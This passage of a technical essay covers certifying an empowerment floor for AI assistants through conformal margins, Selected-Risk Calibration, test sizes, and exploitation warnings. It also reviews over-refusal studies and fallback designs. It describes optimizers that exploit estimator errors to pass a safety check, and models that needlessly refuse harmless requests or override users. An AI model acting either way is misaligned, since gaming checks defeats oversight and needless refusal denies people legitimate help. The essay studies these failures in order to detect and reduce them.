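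A separate experiment on the reactor and the chemical plant shows that the optimizer's choices caused the failure. Over 30 runs, the margins covered 90% to 99% of random inputs, but coverage at the points the optimizer chose fell below 90% in 26 runs and to 17% in the worst. To check whether the learned constraint was poor everywhere near the limit, the researchers also tested random points equally close to it. The margin covered these better than the chosen points in almost every run, by 12 to 70 percentage points. They also added a penalty that pulled the optimizer towards a known safe point. As the penalty grew, coverage at the chosen points rose to 100% in 28 of the 30 runs.

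These results conflict with the good ones for C-MICL on the same reactor. The experiment's closest match to C-MICL used a neural network, a margin scaled by predicted error, and objectives drawn the way Ovalle and colleagues drew theirs. In all five runs of that setup, coverage at the points the optimizer chose was below 90%. A conformal margin may therefore work in one implementation and fail in a similar one, and the designer can find out which has happened only by testing it on points the optimizer chooses.

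### Repairs that avoid testing the chosen plans

Statisticians often reweight calibration data to correct for a mismatch with later use. If the optimizer picks some kind of plan ten times as often as random sampling does, each calibration example of that kind counts ten times. But when the floor is binding, the estimate for every chosen plan exactly equals the floor plus the margin. If errors vary continuously, a random plan has zero probability of meeting that equality, so there are no calibration examples to give more weight. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* proves this for margins of the kind described here. In its certification study, the constraint was binding at 64% of the chosen points for the reactor and 70% for the chemical plant.

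Reweighting can still work for an assistant that chooses its actions at random, as a language model does. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) start with a policy known to be safe and a new one trained for higher reward. They cap the new policy's probability for each action at β times the safe policy's, then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. With β = 5, an action that the safe policy takes 1% of the time is capped at 5% before rescaling, even if the new policy would take it 60% of the time. They start with a very small β and raise it in steps. At each step, they reweight the safe policy's records to predict the violation rate, and they stop before the prediction exceeds the tolerated rate α.

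The average loss under the resulting policy is provably at most α plus a term for how much β would change if one record were different. In an experiment where a language model designed artificial sequences, more than 80% of the proposals eventually broke the rules without this control. The method kept the rate of violations to the chosen level, and moderate control slightly improved the best designs.

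To apply this to empowerment, a designer needs an assistant that already meets the floor, along with records of people's true empowerment while they use it. The records must include every action the new assistant might take. If the safe assistant never locks a door, the cap prevents the new one from locking it. The guarantee also holds only on average across situations.

Bao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems*, calibrate the whole set of allowed plans. For each calibration situation, they find the smallest margin that excludes every plan that violates the true constraint, and then take a high quantile of those margins. In a new situation from the same source, there is then a probability of at least 1 − α that all the allowed plans are safe, so the guarantee holds whichever one the optimizer chooses. But testers have to know the true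 empowerment under every possible plan in each calibration situation, which they can compute in a small grid world but not in somebody's home.

### Selected-Risk Calibration

Selected-Risk Calibration (SRC) accepts that errors at chosen points are different and measures them there. It treats a task together with the plan the optimizer returns for it as one random draw. The designer specifies a distribution of tasks and a few candidate margins, for example one that is constant and others that widen where a model predicts larger errors. The procedure then uses a fresh set of tasks for each step:

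1. Adjust the size of each candidate until all of them lose the same amount of task performance.
2. Run the optimizer with each candidate on 300 new tasks, check the true constraint for every returned plan, and keep the candidate with the fewest violations.
3. Run the optimizer with that candidate on another 300 tasks and count the violations. Certify the margin if the count is low enough, and otherwise return nothing.

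The target in the main study was a violation rate of at most 12%, or 36 violations in 300, but a margin was certified only if it had 19 or fewer. The study tested 40 margins. To have a 95% chance that every certified margin met the target, each test could have at most a 0.125% chance of certifying a bad one. If the true rate is above 12%, the chance of seeing 19 or fewer violations is below 0.125%. If only one margin had been tested, up to 26 violations would have been acceptable.

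SRC certified 28 of the 40 margins. The researchers checked 22 of these on 200 further tasks each, and the highest violation rate was 5%. They also checked eight of the rejected margins, all of which had violation rates above 12%. When they repeated the certification with new tasks, 39 of the 40 decisions were the same.

Another experiment compared a margin learned from errors at chosen points with other methods. The table gives each method's violation rate, averaged over up to five runs, when every method lost as much task performance as C-MICL in its published form. The ensemble had five models and accepted a point when enough of them did.

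| Method | Methane reactor | Chemical plant | Water network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRC's learned margin | 7% | 8% | 10% |
| C-MICL | 33% | 34% | 44% |
| C-MICL retrained with SRC's extra data | 12% | 23% | 43% |
| Ensemble | 27% | 20% | 7% |
| Larger constant margin | 26% | 20% | 22% |

SRC's margin had no more violations than its rival in 57 of 62 comparisons across all budgets and methods. The third row shows that much of its advantage on the reactor came from training on points the optimizer chose and points near the limit, which C-MICL could also do. The ensemble did slightly better on the water network, where the learned constraint was the most accurate. With a quarter of the budget, SRC's margin still had violation rates of 18% to 42%, so training on chosen points doesn't replace the certification step.

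The procedure requires many checks against the truth. Comparing five candidates on 300 tasks takes 1,500 checks and certification takes another 300, or 1,800 in total at each level of cost. A simulator can do this easily. The certificate applies only to the optimizer tested, because a different optimizer, or the same one given more search time, may return different plans. It covers the specified mix of tasks as a whole, not each type within it. If 5% of future tasks are of a kind the test didn't include, the violation rate can be up to five percentage points higher.

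### A test for an empowerment floor

The proof behind SRC's certificate doesn't depend on what the constraint measures, so it holds for human empowerment if testers can check whether a plan violates the floor. The violation rates from reactors and water pipes don't carry over. A designer who already has a margin can skip the comparison of candidates and run only the final test:

1. Fix the assistant, the estimator, the floor, the margin and the search time.
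2. Draw new tasks, including many in which taking options away from the person would earn more reward.
3. Let the assistant optimize each task against the estimator as it would in use.
4. Measure the person's true empowerment under the chosen plan, without using the estimator.
5. Count the plans that leave the person below the floor, and record by how much.

Evaluators should count violations separately on tasks that give the assistant an incentive to violate the floor. If only one task in ten does, and the assistant violates the floor in 10% of those and none of the others, the overall rate is 1%, which looks reassuring.

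In a small simulated world, testers can compute the true empowerment with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. For example, five actions and a horizon of three steps give only 125 action sequences per state. This is a good way to find out whether a method works at all, but it provides little evidence about how the method would perform in a real home. In larger simulations, a simulated person can carry out randomly assigned actions, as long as the testers don't simulate that person with the estimator's own human model.

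A practical way to check a 3-bit floor with real people is to list eight different outcomes and ask the person to bring about each one while the assistant is running. Testers should repeat the requests, because if every option works only 80% of the time, the person still has a 17% chance of succeeding at all eight on the first try. If the floor applies in every state, they must also test more than one state. When a plan passes through 100 states and violates the floor in one, checking a single random state will usually miss the violation.

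The number of plans to test follows from a short calculation. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. To certify a rate below 1% with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5% when p is 1%:

0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The designer therefore needs 299 tests with no violations. The last column gives the number needed if the rule, fixed in advance, allows one violation.

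| Violation rate to rule out | Tests with no violation | Tests with at most one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A good assistant can easily fail such a test. One with a true violation rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 tests without a violation. The designer will then be tempted to adjust the margin and try again, but retrying requires new tasks and a stricter rule. If the designer tries ten versions, each must complete 528 tests without a violation to give 95% confidence in any that passes.

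Imperfect measurements weaken the result further. If the check detects only half of all violations, 299 clean tests rule out violation rates of 2% or more, instead of 1% or more. The tests also have to be independent, so each plan should come from a different household. The decoder bound needs roughly 330 randomly assigned actions per plan for an accuracy of half a bit, so measuring every plan this way takes nearly 100,000 actions. Most designers will probably run the full test in simulation and use a much smaller sample with people. The smaller sample can reveal that a floor fails, but it isn't enough to certify that the floor works.

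### Signs of exploitation during training

The most useful warning before the final test is a growing gap between the estimate used in training and one from a held-out estimator. When the floor is binding, the training estimate stays at the threshold, so a chart of that estimate alone looks stable even as the held-out estimate falls. If the training estimate stays at 3 bits while the held-out one drops from 2.9 to 2.4, the optimizer has probably found errors that only the training estimator makes. The designer can't use the held-out estimator in any decision, including which version of the assistant to keep, without starting to select for its errors too.

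The designer can check for other signs using only the training estimator. The estimate may drop sharply when the designer groups similar outcomes together, as it would if most of the bits came from a mug being in eight slightly different positions. The penalty weight on violations may also fall while task reward jumps, even though nobody can name an option the person has regained.

The two comparisons from the reactor experiment help testers find the cause of violations. First, they can measure the estimator's error on random plans whose estimates are as close to the threshold as those of the chosen plans. If the estimator is accurate on the random plans, the search is causing the violations. Second, they can gradually reduce the task reward and see whether the violations disappear.

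### Evidence from real conversations

It is hard to list the outcomes a person could bring about with an assistant that works through conversation, but transcripts allow a different kind of check. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude by whether they could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's value judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Among the severe cases, potential to distort beliefs was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these effects.

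Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by what happens to the user, and explicitly not by the user's capacities, so it differs from empowerment in bits. Someone who sends a message written by the assistant and regrets it counts as disempowered, even though they could have written their own. Losing a skill doesn't count unless the user needs it to see the world accurately or to act on their values. A floor on potential empowerment could therefore hold perfectly while cases like the regretted message continued.

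The study is useful because its errors are mostly unrelated to those of an empowerment estimator. A designer could compare conversations before and after introducing a floor, and a rise in such cases would be a reason to investigate. Detecting a halving of the 0.076% rate requires about 62,000 conversations in each group. Over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one severity level of a human's, but it could still confuse neighbouring levels. It also rated each conversation alone, so it missed most of what users did afterwards.

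User approval can't serve as the check. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings were below average only where users had visibly acted on the assistant's words or judgments against their own values, and often regretted it. Interviews have a similar weakness. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), a study of 51 daily chatbot users, warns that people who feel more capable may not have more real power or lasting ability.

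*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable picture. In 72% of 249,834 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026, the human led and the AI assisted, while in 18% the AI worked largely on its own. These figures measure who directed the work, not how many options the person had. The sample also excluded Anthropic's products for agents that act on a user's behalf, where an assistant has more opportunity to remove options. The researchers revised their classification instructions until the resulting labels perfectly matched human labels on the same samples of ten conversations, so the match doesn't show how accurate the labels are on other conversations.

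Trials that measure what people can do are closer to a test of the floor. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people worked with an assistant and were then tested without it. Those who thought aloud in the conversation tended to do better, and those who asked directly for answers tended to do worse. To test a floor, researchers could instead leave the assistant running, assign each person a goal at random, and record how often people reach their goals.

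## What a cautious floor costs in help, and how to set it

An assistant that refused nearly every plan would produce few false passes but would help little. When a designer adds a margin to an empowerment floor, harmless plans fail along with harmful ones, and the person loses the help the harmless plans would have given. How much caution is worthwhile depends on the size of that loss.

### The price of the margin

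In the running example, the floor is 3 bits and the estimator's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 bit. Without a margin, a plan that truly leaves the person 3.5 bits, or about 11 options, passes 84% of the time. A plan that leaves all 16 options, or 4 bits, passes 98% of the time. The 0.95-bit margin, which limits the risk from a search through 1,000 two-bit plans, cuts these rates to 19% and 54%. Doing nothing also leaves the person 4 bits, so with the margin even that would fail 46% of the time.

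A better estimator reduces the help lost for a given level of protection. The last row of the table uses the margin that also stops plans just below the floor.

| Standard deviation of the error | Margin | 3.5-bit plan passes | 4-bit plan passes | False passes among 1,000 two-bit plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 bit | none | 84% | 98% | 23 |
| 0.5 bit | 0.95 bits | 19% | 54% | 0.05 |
| 0.25 bit | none | 98% | over 99.9% | 0.03 |
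| 0.25 bit | 0.97 bits | 3% | 54% | practically none |

With half the error and no margin, the floor stops two-bit plans slightly more often than it did with the 0.95-bit margin, and it lets through almost every harmless plan. Stopping every violation would still sacrifice a lot of help, but less than with the noisier estimator, which would need a margin of 1.95 bits and would then pass a 4-bit plan only 3% of the time. If the errors come from random sampling rather than a shared bias, halving them takes about four times as many recordings.

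These pass rates are for single plans, so the person's actual loss can be smaller or larger. If the assistant has ten equally useful plans that each leave 3.5 bits, and their errors are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one clears the 0.95-bit margin. But if one plan leads through ten states that each leave 4 bits, and the floor applies in every state, the plan has only a 0.2% chance of passing.

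The margin also restricts the assistant when the estimate is exactly right. In the workshop with 16 benches, a 3-bit floor without a margin lets the assistant take eight. With a margin of 0.25 bits, it must leave at least 2^3.25, or about 9.5, benches, so it can take six. With 0.5 bits it can take four, and with 0.95 bits it can take none.

### Landing, spending and other commitments

Du and colleagues' experiment with the lunar-landing game shows how protecting someone's options can interfere with what they want to do. A software copilot shared the controls with a human pilot but couldn't see the landing site, only the pilot's last 20 inputs. Its training reward was the game's reward plus a weight times the variance of the lander's final positions over ten random simulated flights.

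Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots, and 0.001 worked best. At that weight, 20 human players landed successfully 33% of the time, compared with 17% when the copilot's reward left out the variance. Players' comments suggested that the copilot steadied the craft but took away some of their sideways control. When the weight was too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover. The paper gives no landing rates for the other weights, so it doesn't show how quickly success declines. One reviewer asked for a more thorough treatment of the weight. Another suspected that the measure rewards preventing the landing, because flights that start close to the goal more often end in the same place.

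A floor on this measure could be worse for the pilot than a small bonus. Once the craft has landed, its final position no longer varies, so a floor that applies in every state would forbid every landing. The reward for landing can at least outweigh a bonus of 0.001 per unit of variance.

The grid-world test shows a milder drawback: slower help. With a simulated person boxed in at the centre of the grid, an assistant that had to guess between two possible goals got the person to the right one in 2.6 steps on average. An assistant that maximized the person's empowerment took 4.8 steps, or 6.7 with the variance measure. All three always succeeded. But when the goal-guessing assistant had to treat every cell as a possible goal, it succeeded only half the time, so maximizing empowerment is safer when the goal is unclear.

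People often want to make commitments like landing. In an online discussion of human empowerment, Stephen Zhao gives the examples of tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and protesters who volunteer to be tied to a tree. He also points out that the time horizon is hard to choose. If it is too short, the assistant ignores later losses, and if it is too long, it never lets anyone spend their money.

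Suppose someone can afford any one of eight purchases. They have 3 bits of empowerment before they buy and none afterwards, so a 3-bit floor in every state would block all eight purchases and make the money worthless. A designer can avoid this by measuring the person's influence from the moment of choice to its result. The eight purchases then count as eight outcomes only if the assistant would carry out whichever one the person picks, so refusing them would violate the floor.

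This definition has to distinguish options the person gives up from options the assistant talks them out of. Consent alone is weak evidence that the person gave up an option freely, since Sharma and colleagues found that users often approved of conversations with the potential to disempower them. The assistant could ask the person to confirm an irreversible commitment after a delay, and be stricter about those it proposed itself.

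A margin that grows with uncertainty also keeps the assistant in familiar situations. Suppose two plans each leave 3.6 bits, and the margin is 1.89 standard errors. The familiar plan, with a standard error of 0.1 bit, almost always passes, while the unfamiliar one, with a standard error of 0.5 bit, passes about a quarter of the time. The assistant then rarely collects the recordings that would reduce its uncertainty about the unfamiliar plan, and people whose lives differ from those in the existing recordings get less help.

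### Refusals that buy no safety

The best measurements of excessive caution come from language models, because researchers can count how often a model refuses a harmless request. Such a refusal resembles a false rejection, and a harmful answer resembles a false pass. But these models judge the content of requests, not people's options, so we can learn from them how the two kinds of error relate, but not how large the errors would be under an empowerment floor.

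Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*. Results on one set of prompts varied widely, as four of the models show.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). Airavata refused more harmless prompts than any other model and still answered many harmful ones. Over-refusal also varied with the group a prompt mentioned. On another set of prompts, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless ones overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people.

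Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 leading models the same 141 biology prompts in *RefusalBench*, and refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 was best at telling risky prompts from harmless ones, although it ranked seventh by refusal rate. The researchers note that one refusal ends the whole job in an automated research pipeline. If each of ten steps had a 5% chance of a needless refusal, about 40% of harmless jobs would fail.

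Weidener and colleagues measured how well a model tells the prompts apart with Youden's J, which is the share of risky cases refused minus the share of harmless cases refused. J would be a misleading guide to setting a floor's margin, because it describes plans picked at random rather than the ones an optimizer finds. For plans that leave 2 bits and 4 bits in the running example, J is 0.95 without a margin and 0.54 with one, so choosing by J would mean having no margin.

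In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) found a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. He trained four models to carry out 144 tasks with simulated tools, optimizing for safety, helpfulness or both. Across training methods, higher safety went with lower helpfulness (R² = 0.77), and training for both at once only moved the models along the same trade-off line. Yet in the training data, the strategy of gathering information and then offering the user clear options without acting directly usually scored perfectly on safety and highly on helpfulness.

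These findings are compatible because making one model more cautious can trade one kind of error for the other, while a model with better judgment can make fewer errors of both kinds. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* tests this directly by comparing two cost models (models that score how harmful an answer is) trained on the same data. The older one caught all 534 unsafe answers in a test set but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. The newer one flagged only 22 safe answers and missed 8 unsafe ones. When the researchers trained a language model with the new cost model and changed nothing else, the share of answers that people judged both safe and helpful rose from 59% to 66%. Changing the training objective as well raised it to 90%.

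Developers still sometimes choose the extra caution. Anthropic describes a "wider safety margin" for the classifiers that screen requests to Claude Fable 5.1, and accepts that they will block some benign uses. It also reports that on cybersecurity-related coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but refuses more harmless ones.

Some training methods target needless refusals directly. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) constrains a model to refuse each unsafe prompt with high probability and each safe prompt with low probability. The designer of a floor could keep a list of plans that people have found harmless and require the floor to allow them. The list would have to be broad, since the paper's constraints failed to generalize from a smaller data set and the researchers switched to one with 330,000 examples. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with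 Competing Rewards* (2026) trains a model to look for harmless readings of ambiguous prompts, and reports that the model balances safety and refusals better than other open models of its size.

Another remedy is to offer partial help. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes training GPT-5 to be as helpful as its safety limits allow, and reports gains in both safety and helpfulness over refusal-based training. In the workshop, the equivalent is to take four benches when the floor rules out taking eight.

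### How the price rises as the limit tightens

When a limit is binding, the Lagrange multiplier is the rate at which reward falls as the limit tightens. In the workshop, this is easy to calculate if we treat benches as divisible. The assistant's reward is 16 − 2^c at a floor of c bits, so raising the floor reduces the reward at a rate of 2^c × ln 2 points per bit, which is 5.5 at 3 bits and 11.1 at 4 bits. A floor above 4 bits is impossible to meet because the workshop has only 16 benches.

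*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* measures a similar curve for a language model. Its method, LARA, has the model write 20 answers and picks the one with the highest r − λc, where r is a helpfulness score, c is a harmfulness score and λ is the multiplier. LARA sets λ using 2,000 calibration prompts from a training data set, so that the average harmfulness stays below a limit.

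| Limit on average harmfulness | Multiplier λ |
|---|---|
| −3.0 | 0 |
| −3.5 | 0.07 |
| −4.0 | 0.6 |
| −4.25 | 1.7 |
| −4.5 | 17.4 |
| −5.0 | no solution |

The limit causes no loss at −3, but the multiplier rises tenfold between −4.25 and −4.5. A designer can trace the same curve for an empowerment floor by raising the floor in small steps. They should be wary of a floor where the multiplier has started to climb steeply, because a small error in the estimate there may leave the assistant with no plan that meets the floor.

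LARA also includes a margin by recalculating λ on 10,000 resampled versions of the calibration prompts and using the 97.5th percentile. With a limit of −4, average harmfulness was −4.13, which is 0.13 below the limit. Separate reward and cost models showed that raising λ further reduced helpfulness noticeably but harmfulness only a little. GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed with λ. The researchers attribute this to its tendency to treat helpfulness and harmfulness as one quality, but the differences in score may also have been too small for a reader to notice.

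### When no plan passes

If every plan fails the check, the assistant should first find out whether the problem is uncertainty or a real lack of options. It can do this by adding the margin to each estimate instead of subtracting it. With a margin of 0.95 bits, a plan estimated at 3.4 bits could leave the person with up to 4.35, so more information might show that it meets the floor. If the best plan is estimated at 1.8 bits, adding the margin gives only 2.75, and the person is probably below the floor whatever the assistant does.

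Doing nothing can be unsafe in either case. If a person can reach 16 rooms when the assistant opens doors and only two when it doesn't, stopping reduces their empowerment from 4 bits to 1. Plaut's tasks include a request to send firefighters to a burning building, where refusing could be one of the least safe responses.

A fallback policy that already meets the floor solves this problem, and with one the assistant can even learn without violations. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, start with a policy that they know to be strictly safe. Restated for a 3-bit floor and a fallback that leaves the person 4 bits, their algorithm works as follows:

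1. Use the fallback and record what happens.
2. Calculate a pessimistic estimate for the fallback itself. Keep using the fallback until this estimate exceeds 3.5 bits, halfway between the floor and the fallback's true value.
3. From then on, consider every policy whose pessimistic estimate meets the floor. The fallback is one of them, so the set can't be empty.
4. Choose the policy in the set with the highest optimistic estimate of reward, record the results and repeat.

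Optimism about reward leads the assistant to try actions it hasn't tried much, and pessimism about the limit keeps it from trying them too soon. No policy it uses ever violates the limit, with a probability as high as the designer likes. The main term of the bound on reward lost while learning is inversely proportional to the fallback's slack. If the floor is 3 bits, a fallback that leaves 3.5 bits instead of 4 has half the slack, which doubles that term. Without a known safe policy, Liu and colleagues can guarantee only that the total violation stays bounded, and safe episodes offset unsafe ones in that total.

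The guarantee applies only to small worlds with a table entry for every state and action. Its constants are so large that, with 100 states, five actions and ten steps, each combination would need more than 4 billion visits before the pessimistic addition fell to 0.1 per step, where costs range from 0 to 1. The algorithm also limits an expected total over an episode, not the level in each state. It assumes that errors in the observed costs average zero, so the proof would fail for an empowerment estimator with a consistent error.

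A fallback works immediately and needs no judgment from the person, but it gives lower-quality help. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 fell back to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks in one set of tests, mostly science questions. A weaker model's answer is usually better for the user than a refusal. But a fallback that enforces an empowerment floor may stop being safe when the person's circumstances change.

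Asking the person brings in knowledge that the estimator lacks, such as a workshop owner's knowledge of whether there is a second key. It also leaves the decision with the person, and Plaut's results suggest that it needn't reduce helpfulness much. But developers would have to build it in, because all 19 open-weight models he examined, before any training of his own, typically acted at the first opportunity. Frequent questions also wear people out until they agree to everything. Some people can't answer in time, and nobody can report on options they don't know they have.

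Gathering data is the only response that also makes the next decision easier. In the running example, halving the error raises the pass rate of a 4-bit plan from 54% to nearly 100%. But the assistant can record a plan's effects only if somebody lives with them, so it should experiment only where it can quickly restore what it takes away. For example, it could lock the workshop for one minute while the owner stands by, but it can't test the sale of the workshop this way.

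### A hard rule or a soft penalty

The designer can also replace the rule with a fixed penalty for each missing bit, so that the assistant maximizes

J(π) − λ max(0, c − E(π))

Unlike a bonus for empowerment, this penalty gives the assistant no reason to raise empowerment above the floor. It also keeps violations small if λ, the penalty per bit of shortfall, is large. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest possible task reward, and suppose at least one plan meets the floor. That plan incurs no penalty, so the assistant would prefer it to any plan whose penalty exceeded R. The plan it chooses therefore falls short by at most R/λ. If rewards range over 10 points and the penalty is 100 points per bit, the person can end up at most 0.1 bit below the floor.

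*Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses a penalty of this kind and proves a similar bound. The bound limits the average cost estimated by a learned cost model, so it does not cover individual answers or that model's errors. In the experiments, an adjustable penalty between 3 and 10 left many harmful answers to prompts designed to get around safeguards. A fixed penalty of 30 brought every answer within the limit, according to the cost model, but made many answers that were already close to safe much less helpful.

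The best argument for a soft penalty is that it still guides the assistant when no plan meets the floor. A hard rule gives no guidance in that case, whereas a large fixed penalty leads the assistant to choose a plan close to the smallest shortfall. However, a soft penalty requires somebody to cap the task reward. If a new task offers 1,000 points, a penalty of 100 points per bit is too small to protect anyone. A hard rule needs no cap, but it constrains only the estimate, so it can still allow a violation. A reasonable compromise is to use a hard rule with a margin in normal operation, and a large penalty only when no plan passes and the fallback also misses the floor.

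### Choosing the floor, the margin and the fallback

The right margin depends on what each error costs. For a single plan that nobody has searched for, equal costs would mean no margin at all. A search changes this. Suppose the assistant has 1,000 tempting plans that leave 2 bits, one useful plan that leaves 4 bits, and a safe fallback. If any tempting plan passes, the assistant picks one, which is a false pass. If none passes and the useful plan fails too, the person gets only the fallback, which is a false rejection. The expected cost is then

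P(false pass) × (cost of a false pass) + P(false rejection) × (cost of a false rejection)

The table gives the margin that minimizes this sum for a 3-bit floor. It also gives the expected loss as a percentage of the loss from one false rejection, so always using the fallback would score 100%.

| Cost of a false pass, relative to a false rejection | Best margin, error 0.5 bit | Expected cost | Best margin, error 0.25 bit | Expected cost |
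|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.80 bits | 44% | 0.22 bits | 0.1% |
| 10 times | 1.15 bits | 70% | 0.28 bits | 0.4% |
| 100 times | 1.45 bits | 86% | 0.36 bits | 0.8% |

With the noisier estimator, the best margin is large even when the two errors are equally bad. Treating a false pass as 100 times as bad adds only 0.65 bits to the margin, but it removes most of the benefit of having the assistant. Halving the estimator's error helps far more than fine-tuning the margin. These figures assume independent, normally distributed estimation errors and ignore plans just below the floor, so they are a starting point for tests on the plans the optimizer chooses.

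A designer can put these pieces together as follows:

1. List the outcomes the person needs to be able to choose between, and set the floor at log2 of their number.
2. Sort the assistant's possible actions by whether the person could undo the resulting loss, and how quickly. An action counts as reversible only if the person could still notice the loss and get it reversed afterwards. Disabling their phone may fail this test even if switching it back on is easy.
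3. Estimate the cost of each error for each kind of action. For a reversible loss, the cost of a false pass is roughly the harm per day times the number of days before somebody fixes it. The cost of a false rejection is the value of the help minus the value of what the fallback provides.
4. Measure the estimator's error on plans the optimizer chooses, and calculate a margin for each kind of action.
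5. Check that the current situation passes. For it to pass 95% of the time, the floor can be no higher than the person's present empowerment minus the margin and 1.64 standard errors. With 4 bits, a 0.95-bit margin and a standard error of 0.5 bit, that is 2.2 bits, or fewer than five options. If the person needs more than that, the designer needs a better estimator.
6. Choose a fallback that meets the floor according to evidence independent of the estimator, and decide when the assistant should ask or collect data first.
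7. Run the final test, and count needless refusals as well as violations.

For a household robot, locking a workshop that the owner has a key to might belong in the top row of the table. The robot could lock it with a margin of 0.8 bits and unlock it if the owner objects. Throwing away the owner's tools might belong in the bottom row, where even the best margin saves only 14% compared with always using the fallback. It would be simpler to have the robot ask every time before throwing tools away.
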